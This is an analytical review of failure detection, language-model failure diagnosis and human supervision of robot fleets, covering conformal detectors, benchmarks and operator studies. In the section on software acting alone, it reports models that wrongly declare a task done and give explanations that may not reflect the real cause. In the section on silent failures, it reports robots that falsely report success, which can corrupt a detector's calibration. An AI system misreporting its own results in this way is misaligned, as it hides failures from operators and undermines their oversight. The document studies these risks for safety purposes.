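Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied conformal calibration to requests for help a year before Sentinel. Their system, KnowNo, uses a language model to plan the robot's next step. If a person tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one, the model lists possible steps and scores each. A calibration set of 400 scenarios determines the minimum score a step needs to stay on the list. If one step remains, the robot carries it out, and if several remain, it asks a person. Robots using KnowNo needed 10 to 24 percent less help than with the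 methods the researchers compared it to. KnowNo's guarantee covers the share of tasks the robot completes, but it assumes that the person always answers correctly and that new scenarios resemble the calibration ones.

Failure scores also rise and fall during a normal run, so FAIL-Detect and SAFE use a threshold that changes over time. At each moment, it equals the average score of successful runs plus a margin wide enough to keep a chosen share of successful runs below the threshold from start to finish. Setting the limit separately for each moment would allow more false alarms. With 20 independent checks, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, 64 percent of successful runs would trigger at least one.

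### Detection rates, false alarms and timing

Sentinel's best real-robot result comes from a task in which a wheeled robot with an arm had to push a chair into place. Sentinel detected all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successes, and the alarms came 9.6 seconds into the run on average. Ten failures are too few to estimate the miss rate precisely, since a detector that misses a quarter of failures would still catch all ten about 6 percent of the time.

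Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on five tasks: sorting blocks, stacking blocks, pushing a T-shaped block, folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair. The table gives averages over all five. An alarm requires either both signals (an unfamiliar scene and scattered actions) or just one. Alarm times are given as a share of the time limit and cover only the failures that the detector caught.

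| Condition for an alarm in FIPER | Failures detected | False alarms in successful runs | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals, separate limit for each moment | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Both signals, conformal band over the whole run | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Either signal, constant conformal threshold | 93% | 57% | 20% |
| Either signal, separate limit for each moment | 100% | 95% | 2% |

The researchers prefer the version in the first row, but the conformal guarantee does not cover it because it sets a separate limit for each moment. The guaranteed version in the second row misses three times as many failures. Even its 16 percent false-alarm rate is above the 1 to 10 percent the researchers aimed for, probably in part because the tests included altered conditions. Balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs without an alarm, ranged from 66 percent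 for sorting blocks to 96 percent for pushing the chair. An alarm that always sounded would get 50 percent. All these figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose each method's settings based on results from the same five tasks.

FAIL-Detect reached a balanced accuracy of about 76 percent in simulation and 74 percent on real robots that folded a towel or wiped up a spill. These figures average the best results among several candidate scores, so anyone who must choose one score in advance should expect lower accuracy. On average, the fastest scores raised the alarm before a successful run would have finished, and the alarms often coincided with a visible event, such as a part slipping out of the gripper.

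*SAFE* has the largest real-robot test of the four, with 13 tasks and 30 successes and 30 failures for each. It measures how often a detector scores a failed run higher than a successful one, which would be 50 percent with random guessing. The better of *SAFE*'s two versions reached 87 percent on the ten tasks used for training and 64 percent on the three held out of training. The best competing method fell from 80 to 60 percent. In simulation the drop was much smaller, and the detector reached 78 percent on new tasks. The researchers suspect that failures had less in common across the real tasks, which were more varied.

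A person also marked the moment in each failed run when somebody should have stepped in, and some alarms came well before it. With one policy on LIBERO, the detector flagged 40 percent of the failures right after the first time step. The robot has hardly moved by then, so these alarms must depend on the scene, the instruction and the policy's first response to them. In effect, they predict that the job will be hard, which could help in choosing jobs to send to an operator in advance. But an operator who opens such an alarm will see a robot doing nothing wrong.

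Most tests count any alarm in a failed run as correct, whatever triggered it. *FailureSpot* (2026) tests detection more strictly by scoring every moment of a run and comparing the time of the alarm with the time the failure began. *ReAP* (2026) moves from recognizing failures in images to predicting the risk of an action.

Each group's method does best in its own tests, which is a reason to discount all the results a little. STAC was right about 96 percent of runs in one of Agia and colleagues' simulated tasks but averaged 68 percent balanced accuracy in the tests by Römer and colleagues. In those tests, the best score from FAIL-Detect averaged 69 percent. The tasks differ, and researchers presumably tune their own method more carefully than a competitor's.

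### Why the guarantee lapses when conditions change

The calibration argument works only if a new run's score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the old scores. Suppose rain makes the camera images look unfamiliar and adds 0.15 to every score, even though the robot works as well as before. Any run that would have scored above 0.46 in dry weather now exceeds the threshold of 0.61. If seven of the 19 dry runs scored above 0.46, the false-alarm rate rises from 10 percent to about 37 percent.

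In a severe case of this, Xu and colleagues calibrated the towel-folding detector on runs that began with a flat towel, then tested it on runs that began with a crumpled towel and a blue spatula beside it. The robot still folded the towel in 58 percent of runs. In changed settings like this one, most scores became less accurate, and some flagged nearly every run, including the successful ones. Some successful runs were slow or jerky, and the researchers suggest that these should perhaps count as failures. An operator with eight other robots would be unlikely to agree that a slow robot needs help, though a slow run may be a useful early sign of trouble.

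New tasks can also break the guarantee. On three of five benchmarks in *SAFE*, false alarms exceeded the chosen rate when the researchers calibrated on familiar tasks and tested on new ones. In Agia and colleagues' tests, three detectors flagged every successful run once the researchers changed the size of a box that the robots had to close. These detectors scored only how unfamiliar the scene looked. A policy can often cope with an unfamiliar scene, so FIPER requires both signals, partly to avoid such false alarms.

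Recalibrating with successful runs from the new setting restores much of the accuracy, and Xu and colleagues did this for the towel. A delivery fleet would need such runs for each kind of weather, street and season, with at least 99 of each for a 1 percent guarantee. *SAFECAST* (2026) tries to avoid this repeated work by changing the data used to train and calibrate a detector like the one in *SAFE*, so that the detector stays reliable when conditions change.

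Changes that lower the detector's scores are harder to notice. If a smeared lens makes every scene look alike, false alarms become rarer and misses more common. The guarantee on false alarms still holds, and the only change the operator sees is fewer alerts.

### Technical causes of silent failures

Most of the failures that these detectors miss fall into four groups, according to why the scores stay low.

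A policy that confidently does the wrong task, such as placing an object firmly and smoothly in the wrong spot, produces neither scattered actions nor changing plans. When Agia and colleagues altered two simulated tasks so that the robots mostly failed in this steady way, STAC caught 44 percent of the failures. Adding the vision-language model raised this to 93 percent, but it also raised the false alarm rate by 7 percentage points. KnowNo has the same weakness, because if the only step left on its list is the wrong one, the robot carries it out without asking. FIPER's design means it will tend to miss a confident error in a familiar scene, where neither of its signals is present. Learning from past failures helps to some extent. For example, the detector in *SAFE* caught robots that missed their grip on an object and then moved as if putting it down.

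Slow drift, such as a sidewalk robot's position estimate slipping by a few centimetres a minute, raises a detector's score only slightly at any one moment. FAIL-Detect's scores use only the last two observations, so a robot that moves a little further off course every second may never look unusual. STAC adds up its differences from the start of the run, which should expose a small but persistent problem. However, Römer and colleagues found that running totals gave much later alarms than a window of recent moments, and worked largely because failed runs last longer. *SAFE* reports that some failed runs looked plausible to the human annotator until time ran out, and predicts that such failures will be hard for detectors too.

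All four detectors rely on camera images, so they miss harm outside the camera's view. The tests do not count such harm either, because they define failure as the robot not completing its task. A run in which an arm folds a towel correctly but knocks a cup off the table behind it counts as a success. Xu and colleagues found that their scores sometimes relied more on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the images, and they suggest adding sound and touch. A microphone or contact sensor might tell an operator that a delivery robot has clipped someone's ankle, but none of these tests measures whether it would.

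In a benchmark, the simulator or a person decides whether each run succeeded. A working fleet may have only the robot's own report. If the robot wrongly reports success, monitoring of that job can end, and the robot moves on to its next job without alerting the operator.

False reports of success can also corrupt the calibration. Suppose two low-scoring runs among the 19 in the earlier example were replaced by failed runs that the log recorded as successes, with scores of 0.88 and 0.93. The 18th-lowest score would rise from 0.61 to 0.88. The detector's false-alarm rate would then look excellent even though it missed most failures.

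These causes can combine, and some failures have other causes. For example, the front-desk robots whose conversation froze while their arms kept moving had a software fault that none of these detectors was built to find.

### What frequent failures in a benchmark hide

Researchers need failures to test a detector, so they cause them by resizing blocks, moving targets, raising a camera by 10 centimetres in the middle of a run or adding a spatula to the table. They also leave out tasks at which the robot rarely or never fails. *SAFE* excludes picking up a can of Coke because the policy succeeded 98 percent of the time, and Xu and colleagues left out a lifting task with no failures. Their robot folded a flat towel correctly in 48 of 50 runs, so they made sure that the test set included the few failures. A fleet that companies trust on public streets should have a failure rate closer to that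 of the excluded tasks than to that of the included ones.

Balanced accuracy is therefore a poor guide to an operator's workload. Most flags are false when failures are rare, as calculated earlier, and workload also depends on how long each job takes, which per-run percentages don't include. Suppose 50 robots each do ten-minute jobs. With false alarms in 5 percent of jobs, the operator gets one every four minutes on average, and at FIPER's 35 percent, one about every 34 seconds. Each false alarm interrupts a robot that was working acceptably, which reduces the fleet's neglect time. Limiting false alarms to no more than one in 1,000 successful jobs would require at least 999 successful calibration runs, all from conditions like those the fleet will meet.

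Failures that researchers create may also differ from those that occur on their own. Many detectors measure how unfamiliar a scene looks, and a moved camera or an oddly sized block looks unfamiliar from the start. Once engineers have fixed the common problems in a mature fleet, a larger share of the remaining failures may come from ordinary-looking scenes, where these detectors are weakest. A benchmark that consists mostly of altered scenes would then overstate the detection rate for that fleet.

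A fleet's own alarm records cannot correct this, since they contain no silent failures. To estimate how many failures the software misses, a company would have to pick random runs that raised no alarm and check from the street or the customer's side whether the job went well. If 300 such runs all went well, the share of silent failures among them is probably below 1 percent. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without a failure.

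## Benchmark tests of software that summarizes a problem and proposes a fix

After a detector raises an alarm, other software can summarize the problem, name a likely cause and propose a fix. Since 2023, researchers have tested language models, which read and write text, and vision-language models for this work. Most of these tests, like those of the detectors, use robot arms doing kitchen and tabletop tasks.

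### A dropped pot, from sensor data to plan

*REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023) includes the full log of a simulated robot that dropped a pot while trying to boil water. The robot records colour and depth video, sound and the state of its gripper, and the software turns these recordings into text. It first identifies the objects in each frame, using a detector on a real robot or data from the simulator. Fixed rules then turn the objects' positions into phrases. For example, the pot is "inside" the sink if more than half of its measured points lie within the sink's outline. The software also compares each loud stretch of sound with a list of labels, such as running water or a falling object.

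Next, it keeps only the moments when something changed: a new relation between objects, the start or end of a sound, or the end of a step in the robot's plan. This cuts 44 seconds of recording to 15 short entries. The entry for 00:34 has a full pot in the gripper. At 00:36 the gripper is empty and the sound label is "something drops".

The software then prompts GPT-4, a language model, to judge whether each step achieved its aim, giving it only the state at the end of that step. The first five steps pass. The sixth, putting the pot on the fourth burner, fails at 00:44 because there is nothing in the gripper. The end state doesn't show why the gripper is empty. After this failure, the software gives GPT-4 the earlier entries for the first time and prompts it to explain the failure in a sentence or two. GPT-4 returns the explanation that the robot dropped the pot, filled with water, at 00:36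 on its way to the burner.

To propose a fix, GPT-4 receives the original plan, the diagnosis, the current state, the goal and a list of ten permitted actions, such as picking something up or turning it on. In another failed attempt to boil water, the robot put the pot on one burner and lit a different one, and GPT-4 proposed turning off the second burner and turning on the fourth. A plan for the dropped pot would need to send the robot back to the sink, because the log lists the pot as empty from 00:36. The diagnosis mentions only a pot filled with water, so a planner that relied on it alone might put an empty pot on a lit burner. The diagnosis also omits where the water went, which an operator might care about more than the pot.

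Later systems mostly skip the written log and give images straight to a vision-language model. *AHA* (Duan, Pumacay and colleagues, 2024) uses a grid of frames with a row for each camera and a column for each stage of the task. *RoboFAC* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses the whole video. RoboFAC can suggest a sequence of steps if the robot skipped one, or a direction to move the gripper if the robot missed. In *Learning Actionable Manipulation Recovery via Counterfactual Failure Synthesis* (2026), the output has a fixed form: success or failure, one of four failure types, and a correction that the robot's controller can use directly.

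### How often the diagnosis is right

Liu and colleagues tested their system, REFLECT, on 100 simulated failures and 30 with a real arm that a person steered through the mistakes. People then compared each diagnosis with the true cause. In simulation, they accepted 88 percent of the diagnoses when a step had gone wrong and 84 percent when the plan itself was wrong. With the real arm, they accepted 11 of 16 for failed steps and 11 of 14 for wrong plans. Without sound, they accepted only 8 of the 16. In the tests for *I Can Tell What I am Doing* (2024), researchers had to run REFLECT without sound because the robot had no microphone.

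REFLECT's proposed plans fixed 80 of the 100 simulated failures, compared with 50 when the planner received no diagnosis. In one case, a mug would not go into a coffee machine because a cup was already there. The planner moved the cup first when it had the diagnosis, but repeated the original plan when it didn't. This is good evidence that a diagnosis helps software choose a fix. But every run in the test had failed, and the software took that as given, so the results don't measure how often it would diagnose a failure in a successful run.

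Duan and colleagues trained AHA on about 49,000 examples, made by altering successful simulated runs so that they failed in one of seven ways, such as loosening the grip after a grasp. AHA's judgments of whether a step had succeeded were correct 70 percent of the time on new tasks in the same simulator and 64 percent of the time on real-robot failures adapted from REFLECT's. The researchers note that its explanations stay close to the failure types in its training. Those types include an item slipping from the gripper but not a passer-by pulling it out, which AHA would presumably describe as the nearest type it was trained on.

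In RoboFAC, GPT-4o wrote the reference explanations and corrections from the video and a description of the failure, and people then screened them. Another language model graded RoboFAC's answers. A high grade may therefore partly reflect similarity to GPT-4o's way of describing failures. On this test, RoboFAC analysed failures 34 percent more accurately than GPT-4o, which answered without the description.

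That lead disappeared on another group's test. In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) compared models on three sets of real-robot images. Each yes-or-no question is about either a proposed plan or images from before and after a step. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the number of questions in brackets.

| Model | RoboFail, steps (153) | RoboFail, plans (30) | UR5-Fail, steps (140) | UR5-Fail, plans (140) | RoboVQA, steps (357) |
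|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian | 86 | 70 | 77 | 89 | 85 |
| GPT-4o | 80 | 67 | 77 | 85 | 79 |
| RoboFAC | 25 | 5 | 54 | 2 | 52 |

RoboFAC scored 2 percent on plan questions. Guessing would be right about half the time on a balanced set, so poor judgment alone can't explain the score. RoboFAC was trained on videos of whole attempts, while plan questions come with images taken before the attempt starts, and its answers may not have fitted the question. Whatever the reason, an operator could not rely on it for that job.

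GPT-4o's results also depend on who runs the test. It was right 80 percent of the time on RoboFail's steps here but 55 percent of the time in Duan and colleagues' version of RoboFail, which used differently prepared questions. That 25-point gap is much larger than the 6-point gap between Guardian and GPT-4o. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model would probably do better, though it is hard to guess by how much.

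Benchmarks also need to test whether a correct diagnosis leads to a recovery. With RoboFAC's advice, a real robot's success rate over four tasks rose by 29 percent in relative terms, which would take a robot from 50 percent to about 65 percent. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes recovery as "largely unmeasured" and offers more than 2,000 scenarios for measuring it, built from failures that leading robot models produced. The recoveries range from retrying an action to putting the surroundings back in order.

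### Urgency scores for driverless cars

In *FleetAgent*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the test closest to an operator's work with driverless cars, though their software does not answer requests. Each car sends a 40-kilobyte message that lists lane markings, nearby objects with their predicted movements, and the car's planned path, instead of raw camera images, which would take about 25 megabytes. A model in the cloud returns a description of the scene, an explanation, an evaluation of the plan and an urgency score. A score of 0 means safe and efficient, 5 means safe but inefficient, and 10 means immediate danger. The operator decides what to do and replies through the usual remote system.

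The test set has 1,982 examples from recorded drives. In 1,693 of them, the planned path is the one a human driver took. In the other 289, the researchers swapped in a path from a different kind of manoeuvre, such as speeding up behind a slower car. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, drafted the reference descriptions and scores, and people corrected them. A model fails an example if its score is below the reference score or more than 2 points above it. The researchers were stricter about low scores because missing an emergency is usually worse than an unnecessary check. FleetAgent failed on 12.1 percent of the examples and GPT-4o on 13.6 to 16.1 percent, depending on the form of its input.

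These figures need a simple baseline, such as a program that always answers 2. If every path that a human drove deserves a score between 0 and 2, that program would fail on at most the 289 altered paths, or 14.6 percent. It would do better than two of the three GPT-4o results without ever flagging an emergency. The failure rate also counts underestimates and overestimates together, so it can't show how often a car in danger would end up at the bottom of the queue.

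Well-written explanations did not come with better urgency scores. An automatic judge accepted 79 percent of Gemini's explanations and 56 percent of FleetAgent's, which is unsurprising because Gemini had drafted the reference texts. Gemini's urgency scores failed 16 percent of the time, among the worst in the test. Operators therefore can't rely on a well-written explanation as a sign that the ranking beside it is accurate.

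The scores also cannot go straight into Smith's rule, which needs the loss per minute. A 10 means a likely crash and a 5 means a slow journey, so a 10 is not simply twice as bad as a 5. An answer takes 4.4 seconds on average, during which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 60 metres. For a moving car, a score of 10 would usually arrive too late for an operator to prevent the crash, so the ranking should be more useful for cars that have stopped or are moving slowly.

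### Errors that summaries introduce

A summary can omit a hazard because the hazard was missing from the model's input. REFLECT keeps only the objects that the plan mentions and those close to them, so it might never log a child standing behind the robot. FleetAgent's message contains only what the car has detected, so the summary can't include a pedestrian the car overlooked, which is when the operator most needs a summary. FleetAgent also passes on only a fixed number of lanes and objects, those most relevant to the planned path. This shortened the input by 44 percent and left the urgency failure rate about the same, so the discarded items rarely mattered on average, but that average could hide rare scenes in which one of them is the hazard.

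When Liu and colleagues had the language model condense the whole record in its own words instead of using their fixed rules, the share of accepted diagnoses for failed steps in simulation fell from 88 to 56 percent. One of these summaries included the robot's attempt to pick up an egg and the fact that its gripper stayed empty, but left out that the fridge was closed. An operator reading it might well order a second attempt at the grasp.

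Models also make up details, and the people who checked FleetAgent's reference texts had to remove some from Gemini's drafts. That kind of checking is feasible for a dataset but much harder while a robot is waiting. In one of the paper's examples, a car slows to give way to an oncoming vehicle, and Gemini describes the safe stop as unsafe. A false alarm like this moves a car that needs no help up the queue and delays help for the others.

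The wording of an answer does little to show whether it is right. REFLECT's prompts ask for a yes or no and then a brief cause, and AHA and Guardian also answer yes or no. None of these formats allows "unsure", although the people who graded REFLECT's diagnoses could choose it. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a robot switched on a toaster before putting the bread in. GPT-3.5, an older model, wrote that the robot had not managed to insert the bread, while GPT-4 wrote that it had done the steps in the wrong order. Both answers are single, confident sentences, but only the second goes beyond the symptom and points to the fix.

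### When software may act alone

Suppose a fleet sends 1,000 requests a day and software resolves 80 percent of them without an operator. If 1 percent of those 800 answers are wrong, the software takes 8 wrong actions a day that no person sees. If an operator would spend 30 seconds on each request, the software saves 400 minutes of operators' time a day, or 50 minutes for each unseen error. Whether the time saved justifies the errors depends on their consequences.

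Failure rates in the benchmarks are far above 1 percent. REFLECT's plans failed in 20 of 100 simulated cases, and at that rate 800 answers would include 160 failures. A real queue should contain many requests that are easier than staged failures, and some failed plans do no harm. Still, software that acts alone has to be selective about when it acts, and four safeguards can make it so.

A confidence threshold lets the software act only when its estimated chance of being right is high. Suppose a stricter threshold reduces the requests it settles from 800 to 500 and its wrong actions from 8 to 1, but raises the operators' work from 100 minutes to 250. The 300 requests returned to operators include 7 that the software would have gotten wrong, a rate of 2.3 percent, more than double the 1 percent average for all 800. A company that looks only at the average will therefore set the threshold too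 loosely. The threshold also works only if the estimate is lower when the answer is wrong. An answer's wording doesn't show whether it is wrong, so developers need to calibrate a separate score on past requests, much as KnowNo does.

A list of permitted actions limits the damage a wrong answer can do. *Guiding, not Driving* (2025) describes how remote operators can guide cars with short commands such as "wait" or "bypass from left", and software could choose from a similar list. The safest actions are those that the robot can undo. REFLECT lists slicing, cracking an egg and pouring as irreversible. Lighting a burner is reversible, but a fire that it starts isn't. Even waiting isn't safe everywhere, so the list has to depend on where the robot is. If a proposed action is one the robot can't perform, REFLECT replaces it with the most similarly worded action that it can. Software acting alone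 would be safer if it asked a person about any unlisted action.

The software can also check the result. Guardian does this after each step and replans or retries if the check fails. A check that catches three quarters of wrong actions and wrongly flags 15 percent of right ones would find 6 of the 8 errors, but would also flag about 119 of the 792 correct actions. If every flag went to an operator, the operators' share would rise from 200 requests to 325. The check is weaker if it relies on the same camera as the diagnosis. If half of the errors were invisible to that camera, the check would find only 3 of the 8.

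The last safeguard is an escalation rule. *FISRF* (2026) describes a planner that assesses how hard a correction is, then decides whether to seek guidance from a "mentor". In one example, it revises its own plan after the first failed attempt and requests guidance after the second. The models in *From Reasoning to Action* (2026), which control a simulated robot arm, can also end an attempt themselves. The paper's failure analysis counts 968 attempts that ended this way, 681 because the model gave up and 287 because it declared the task done. An operator can treat giving up as a request for help, but wrongly declaring the task done hides the failure from the operator. The paper also warns that the models' explanations of their own failures may not give the real cause, so they are not a safe basis for deciding when to escalate.

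The figure of 8 errors a day also assumes that errors are scattered. In a power cut, a hundred robots could send the same request and receive the same wrong answer within minutes. An escalation rule can limit this by passing the whole group to a person once several similar requests arrive together. Spot checks are too slow to catch such a cluster, and on an ordinary day, someone who reviews 100 of the 800 answers at random has about a one-in-three chance of seeing none of the 8 errors.

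### Reading a summary in a hurry

When an operator makes the decision, the outcome depends on the operator's judgment as well as the software's accuracy. Suppose the software diagnoses 80 of 100 cases correctly. An operator who always accepts its diagnosis is right 80 times, and one who corrects half of the wrong diagnoses is right 90 times. If the second operator also replaces 10 correct diagnoses with wrong ones, the total falls back to 80. Benchmarks measure only the software's accuracy, not how operators change the result. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this about FleetAgent, which they tested offline, and leave studies with operators to future work.

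*What did the Robot do in my Absence?* (Katuwandeniya, Tian and Kulić, 2024) tested how well people could answer questions about robot videos with the help of machine-made summaries. It gave 30 people four 40-minute videos from robots searching tunnels and other underground spaces. For each video, they answered six multiple-choice questions about what the robot had seen and done. One video came without a summary, and participants could play it at up to eight times normal speed. The others came with a summary as a short video, a storyboard of still images or a text. Half of the participants got ready-made summaries, and the other half got summaries in response to queries they typed.

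Ready-made summaries did not significantly improve accuracy or speed over the raw video, and they lowered people's confidence. Summaries made in response to queries helped. With them, people answered an estimated 49 percent of questions about objects correctly, compared with 36 percent with raw video, according to the researchers' fitted model. But people took about two and a half minutes longer with these summaries on a task that took nearly eight minutes with raw video alone.

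The form of the summary mattered at least as much. For ready-made summaries, the same kind of calculation gives 50 percent correct on object questions with a storyboard, 29 percent with a video and 14 percent with text. Text was the quickest to use but the least popular, mainly because it came without evidence people could check. This is a problem for the language-model systems, which mainly produce a few lines of text, and it suggests putting the key image beside each claim. Storyboards did much worse on questions about events, because a still image can't show something happening.

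Some errors came from what the summaries left out. The robot had passed two blue barrels, but the summary videos often showed only the more obvious one, and 16 of the 30 people who watched them answered that it had passed one. People also missed information that a summary included. One ready-made storyboard had a picture of a door that the robot had knocked down, yet 12 of the 15 people who were given it answered that the robot hadn't knocked down a door or that they weren't sure.

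The models in this study had no special training on robot videos, and newer ones would probably miss fewer barrels. The time pressure was also mild, since participants were told to be quick but could spend several minutes on one robot. An operator with a queue may have thirty seconds and no chance to replay the video. A better model would do little for an operator who doesn't notice the fallen door on the screen.

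## Controlled experiments on how many robots a person can run with an aid

A summary helps only an operator who notices what is in it, so researchers also compare how well people supervise several robots with and without an aid. They measure how many robots the operator can run, how much the team achieves (orders packed or victims found, for example), and how many serious errors the operator makes. An aid may improve one of these without improving the others.

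Suppose an unaided operator scores 20 points with four robots, 24 with six and 22 with eight, and an aid raises those scores to 21, 27 and 25. The aid helps at every team size, but six is still the best number of robots. A company could claim that the aid lets one person run eight robots, because 25 is higher than the best unaided score of 24, but the same operator would score 2 points more with six. Most researchers have kept the number of robots fixed. In this example, an experiment with only six robots would show the 3-point gain at that size but not the scores at other sizes.

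### Open lists and forced queues

In *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*, Lewis, Chien and colleagues tested whether software can direct an operator from robot to robot without making the operator less efficient. If it can, the ranking rules of scheduling theory should work on people too. Their two experiments, first published in 2011 and 2012, used simulated wheeled robots that searched an office building. The operator's main job was to spot victims in the camera images and mark them on a map. The robots also broke down at preset points, and the operator then had to drive them by hand to their next waypoint.

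In the first experiment, 30 people with no experience of controlling robots each ran six robots in three 15-minute sessions. One session had no alarms, so the operator had to notice a stuck robot on the map or in its camera picture. In another, a panel showed a tile for each robot that turned yellow when the robot had a problem, and the operator chose which robot to help. In the third, the panel showed one problem at a time in order of arrival, and the next appeared only after the operator had solved the current one or given up on the robot. All the breakdowns were equally hard to fix, so the order of repairs should not have mattered and the two panels should have given equal results.

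Operators reacted faster with the open list. The total time victims were on camera before the operator selected the robot that had found them was 1,303 seconds with the open list, 1,548 with the forced queue and 1,559 with no alarms. Broken robots waited a total of 933 seconds with the open list, 1,120 with the forced queue and 1,210 with no alarms, though only the difference between the open list and no alarms was statistically significant. However, the area covered, the number of victims found and the reported workload did not differ significantly between the sessions.

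The second experiment was a harder test, because theory predicted that one forced queue would do best. Another 30 people ran eight robots with four kinds of breakdown. In a pretest with ten people, a robot that had lost its place on the map took longest to repair, followed by one that obeyed commands two to three seconds late. A robot with a frozen camera or stuck against an obstacle was quickest to repair. The researchers compared the open list with a queue in order of arrival and a queue that always presented the quickest repair first, known as shortest job first. Theory favored shortest job first because it gets the most repairs done in a given time.

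| Average per session | Open list | Shortest job first | Order of arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakdowns repaired | 17.8 | 17.0 | 15.7 |
| Distance the robots travelled | 321 m | 310 m | 293 m |
| Total time from selecting a robot to marking its victim | 389 s | 478 s | 583 s |
| Wrong marks on the map | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Victims on camera that the operator never marked | 15 | 13 | 11 |

Shortest job first did about as well as the open list. The two did not differ significantly in repairs, and the difference in marking time narrowly missed significance. Serving robots in order of arrival was the worst of the three on most measures, including repairs, so the choice of rule mattered when the software chose the next robot.

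The last row shows the opposite pattern, with operators missing the most victims when they had the open list. All the differences in that row were significant. Robots also travelled a little further with the open list, which would put more victims in front of the cameras, but this explains only part of the gap. Per 100 metres, operators missed about 4.7 victims with the open list, 4.2 with shortest job first and 3.8 in order of arrival. Lewis and colleagues suggest that monitoring the panel and choosing robots left operators with the open list less attention for the camera pictures. These operators also reported more frustration. A missed victim is the closest thing in either experiment to a serious error, so an operator who cares most about victims has some reason to prefer the forced queue, even though operators repaired fewer robots with it. The total number of victims found did not differ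 significantly.

### Why directed attention fell short

One explanation is that the software sent people to distant robots. An operator who moves to a nearby robot may recognize the same corridor and furniture, while one who jumps across the building has to get oriented again. Lewis, Chien and colleagues, in *Task Switching and Cognitively Compatible guidance for Control of Multiple Robots*, checked this by measuring the distance between each robot an operator selected and the previous one. In the first experiment, the average jump was about 2 percent shorter with the forced queue than with the open list. In the second, it was 1 percent longer with shortest job first and 7 percent longer in order of arrival. None of these differences was significant, and the researchers concluded that distance did not account for the result.

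The check was crude because it counted every jump, including the many that people made to look for victims. If one jump in three was to a broken robot, and the queue made those jumps 20 percent longer, the average over all jumps would rise by only about 7 percent. Distance could therefore have mattered in the arrival-order queue of the second experiment. It is a poor explanation for the first experiment, where the jumps were not longer.

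Another explanation is the loss of choice. Psychologists have found that switching tasks makes people slower and less accurate, but people who decide when to switch can first finish a thought and prepare for the next task. The forced queues took away the choice of robot but left operators some choice of when to switch, since they could leave an alarm on the screen while marking a victim. The loss of choice also fits the slower interactions in Crandall and colleagues' maze when a "Next" button picked the robot.

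The forced queues also hid information, because the panel showed only one problem at a time. An operator could not see that the next robot was beside the current one, or that three others were waiting. Lewis and colleagues point out that operators therefore had to begin each switch by matching the named robot to its camera picture and its place on the map. The experiments can't separate the effect of hiding information from the effect of removing choice, because the forced queues did both. A panel that showed every problem but still assigned the robot would separate them.

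Shortest job first may also have been the wrong rule for this mission. It maximizes repairs, but the researchers had told participants that finding victims came first. A robot about to enter an unsearched room may be worth fixing before one with an easier fault, and an operator with the full list could act on that. If so, part of the shortfall was not psychological, and a better score for ranking the robots would have removed it. The time from selecting a robot to marking its victim might have helped decide this, but it is reported inconsistently for the first experiment. In the text, the open list is slowest, at 17.6 seconds against 14.9 with no alarms, but the summary table lists the opposite order.

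The researchers tested the distance explanation but did not determine the cause. They still thought that forced queues might do better under heavy time pressure, when choosing between many requests becomes hard and people rely more on automation, but they did not test this.

### Advice that the operator can refuse

The best results come from advising agents, programs that recommend the operator's next action but let the operator choose another. Rosenfeld, Agmon and colleagues (2017), in *Intelligent Agent Supporting Human-Multi-Robot Team Collaboration*, built one for a simulated warehouse where ten robots bring goods to a single worker, who packs orders, unloads items and clears fallen products out of the robots' way. Every few seconds, the agent lists the worker's possible actions and estimates how long an average person would take to do each one and how many orders the warehouse would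 then fill per minute. It recommends the best action on the screen and by voice.

To get the numbers behind the advice, the researchers ran 150 hours of simulation with no worker, which showed how blocked aisles and idle robots slow orders down. They also had 30 students do the job and timed each action. The simplest agent looked one action ahead, and two others looked two and three ahead.

Each test lasted 12.5 minutes and included 26 orders. In the first comparison, 30 computer science students practised the job without advice, and a week later half did it again with the one-step agent and half without. The advised students packed 24 orders on average and the others 22. In a second group of 30 computer science students, those with the two-step agent packed 25 orders and those with the one-step agent 23.8. In a third group, 30 students of other subjects packed 21.2 orders with the three-step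 agent and 18.4 with the two-step agent. All three differences were statistically significant, and reported workload did not change significantly. Students in the first two groups had little room to do better, since 25 is almost all of the 26 orders.

The students followed 92 percent of the one-step agent's advice but only 81 percent of the two-step agent's, although the two-step advice was better, perhaps because advice that prepares for a later action looks odd when it appears. The students of other subjects followed over 98 percent of the advice from both agents. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that these students relied on the advice because they were less technical, or that the harder series of orders and breakdowns made everyone rely on it. Either way, a person who accepts nearly all advice offers little protection against bad advice.

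To collect training data for the agent, the researchers timed 30 students who used a much cruder agent, which recommended tasks in order of arrival. These students earned money for each recommendation they followed as well as for each order, and they packed fewer than 8 orders on average. Unaided students packed 22, but the comparison is unfair because they were not paid to follow recommendations and were on their second attempt. Still, the result suggests that a poor ranking can greatly reduce output when people have a reason to follow it.

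An earlier paper with the same title, by Rosenfeld, Agmon and colleagues (2015), covered search and rescue, where one person and ten robots look for coloured objects in a building or a yard. The 44 operators had no specialist training, and 12 of them supervised physical robots on an office floor. Each operator worked once with the agent and once without, a week apart. The researchers report significantly better team performance and operator satisfaction with the agent.

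Barr, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration*, adapted the method to six simulated drones that searched a town for missing people. The drones stopped when their image software detected a possible person, and the operator had to confirm or reject the sighting. The researchers trained the new agent on about 1,000 missions, which they made by slightly altering recordings of a few operators. The agent offered up to three recommendations at a time, such as answering a particular alert, freeing a stuck drone or changing the confidence threshold at which the image software stopped a drone.

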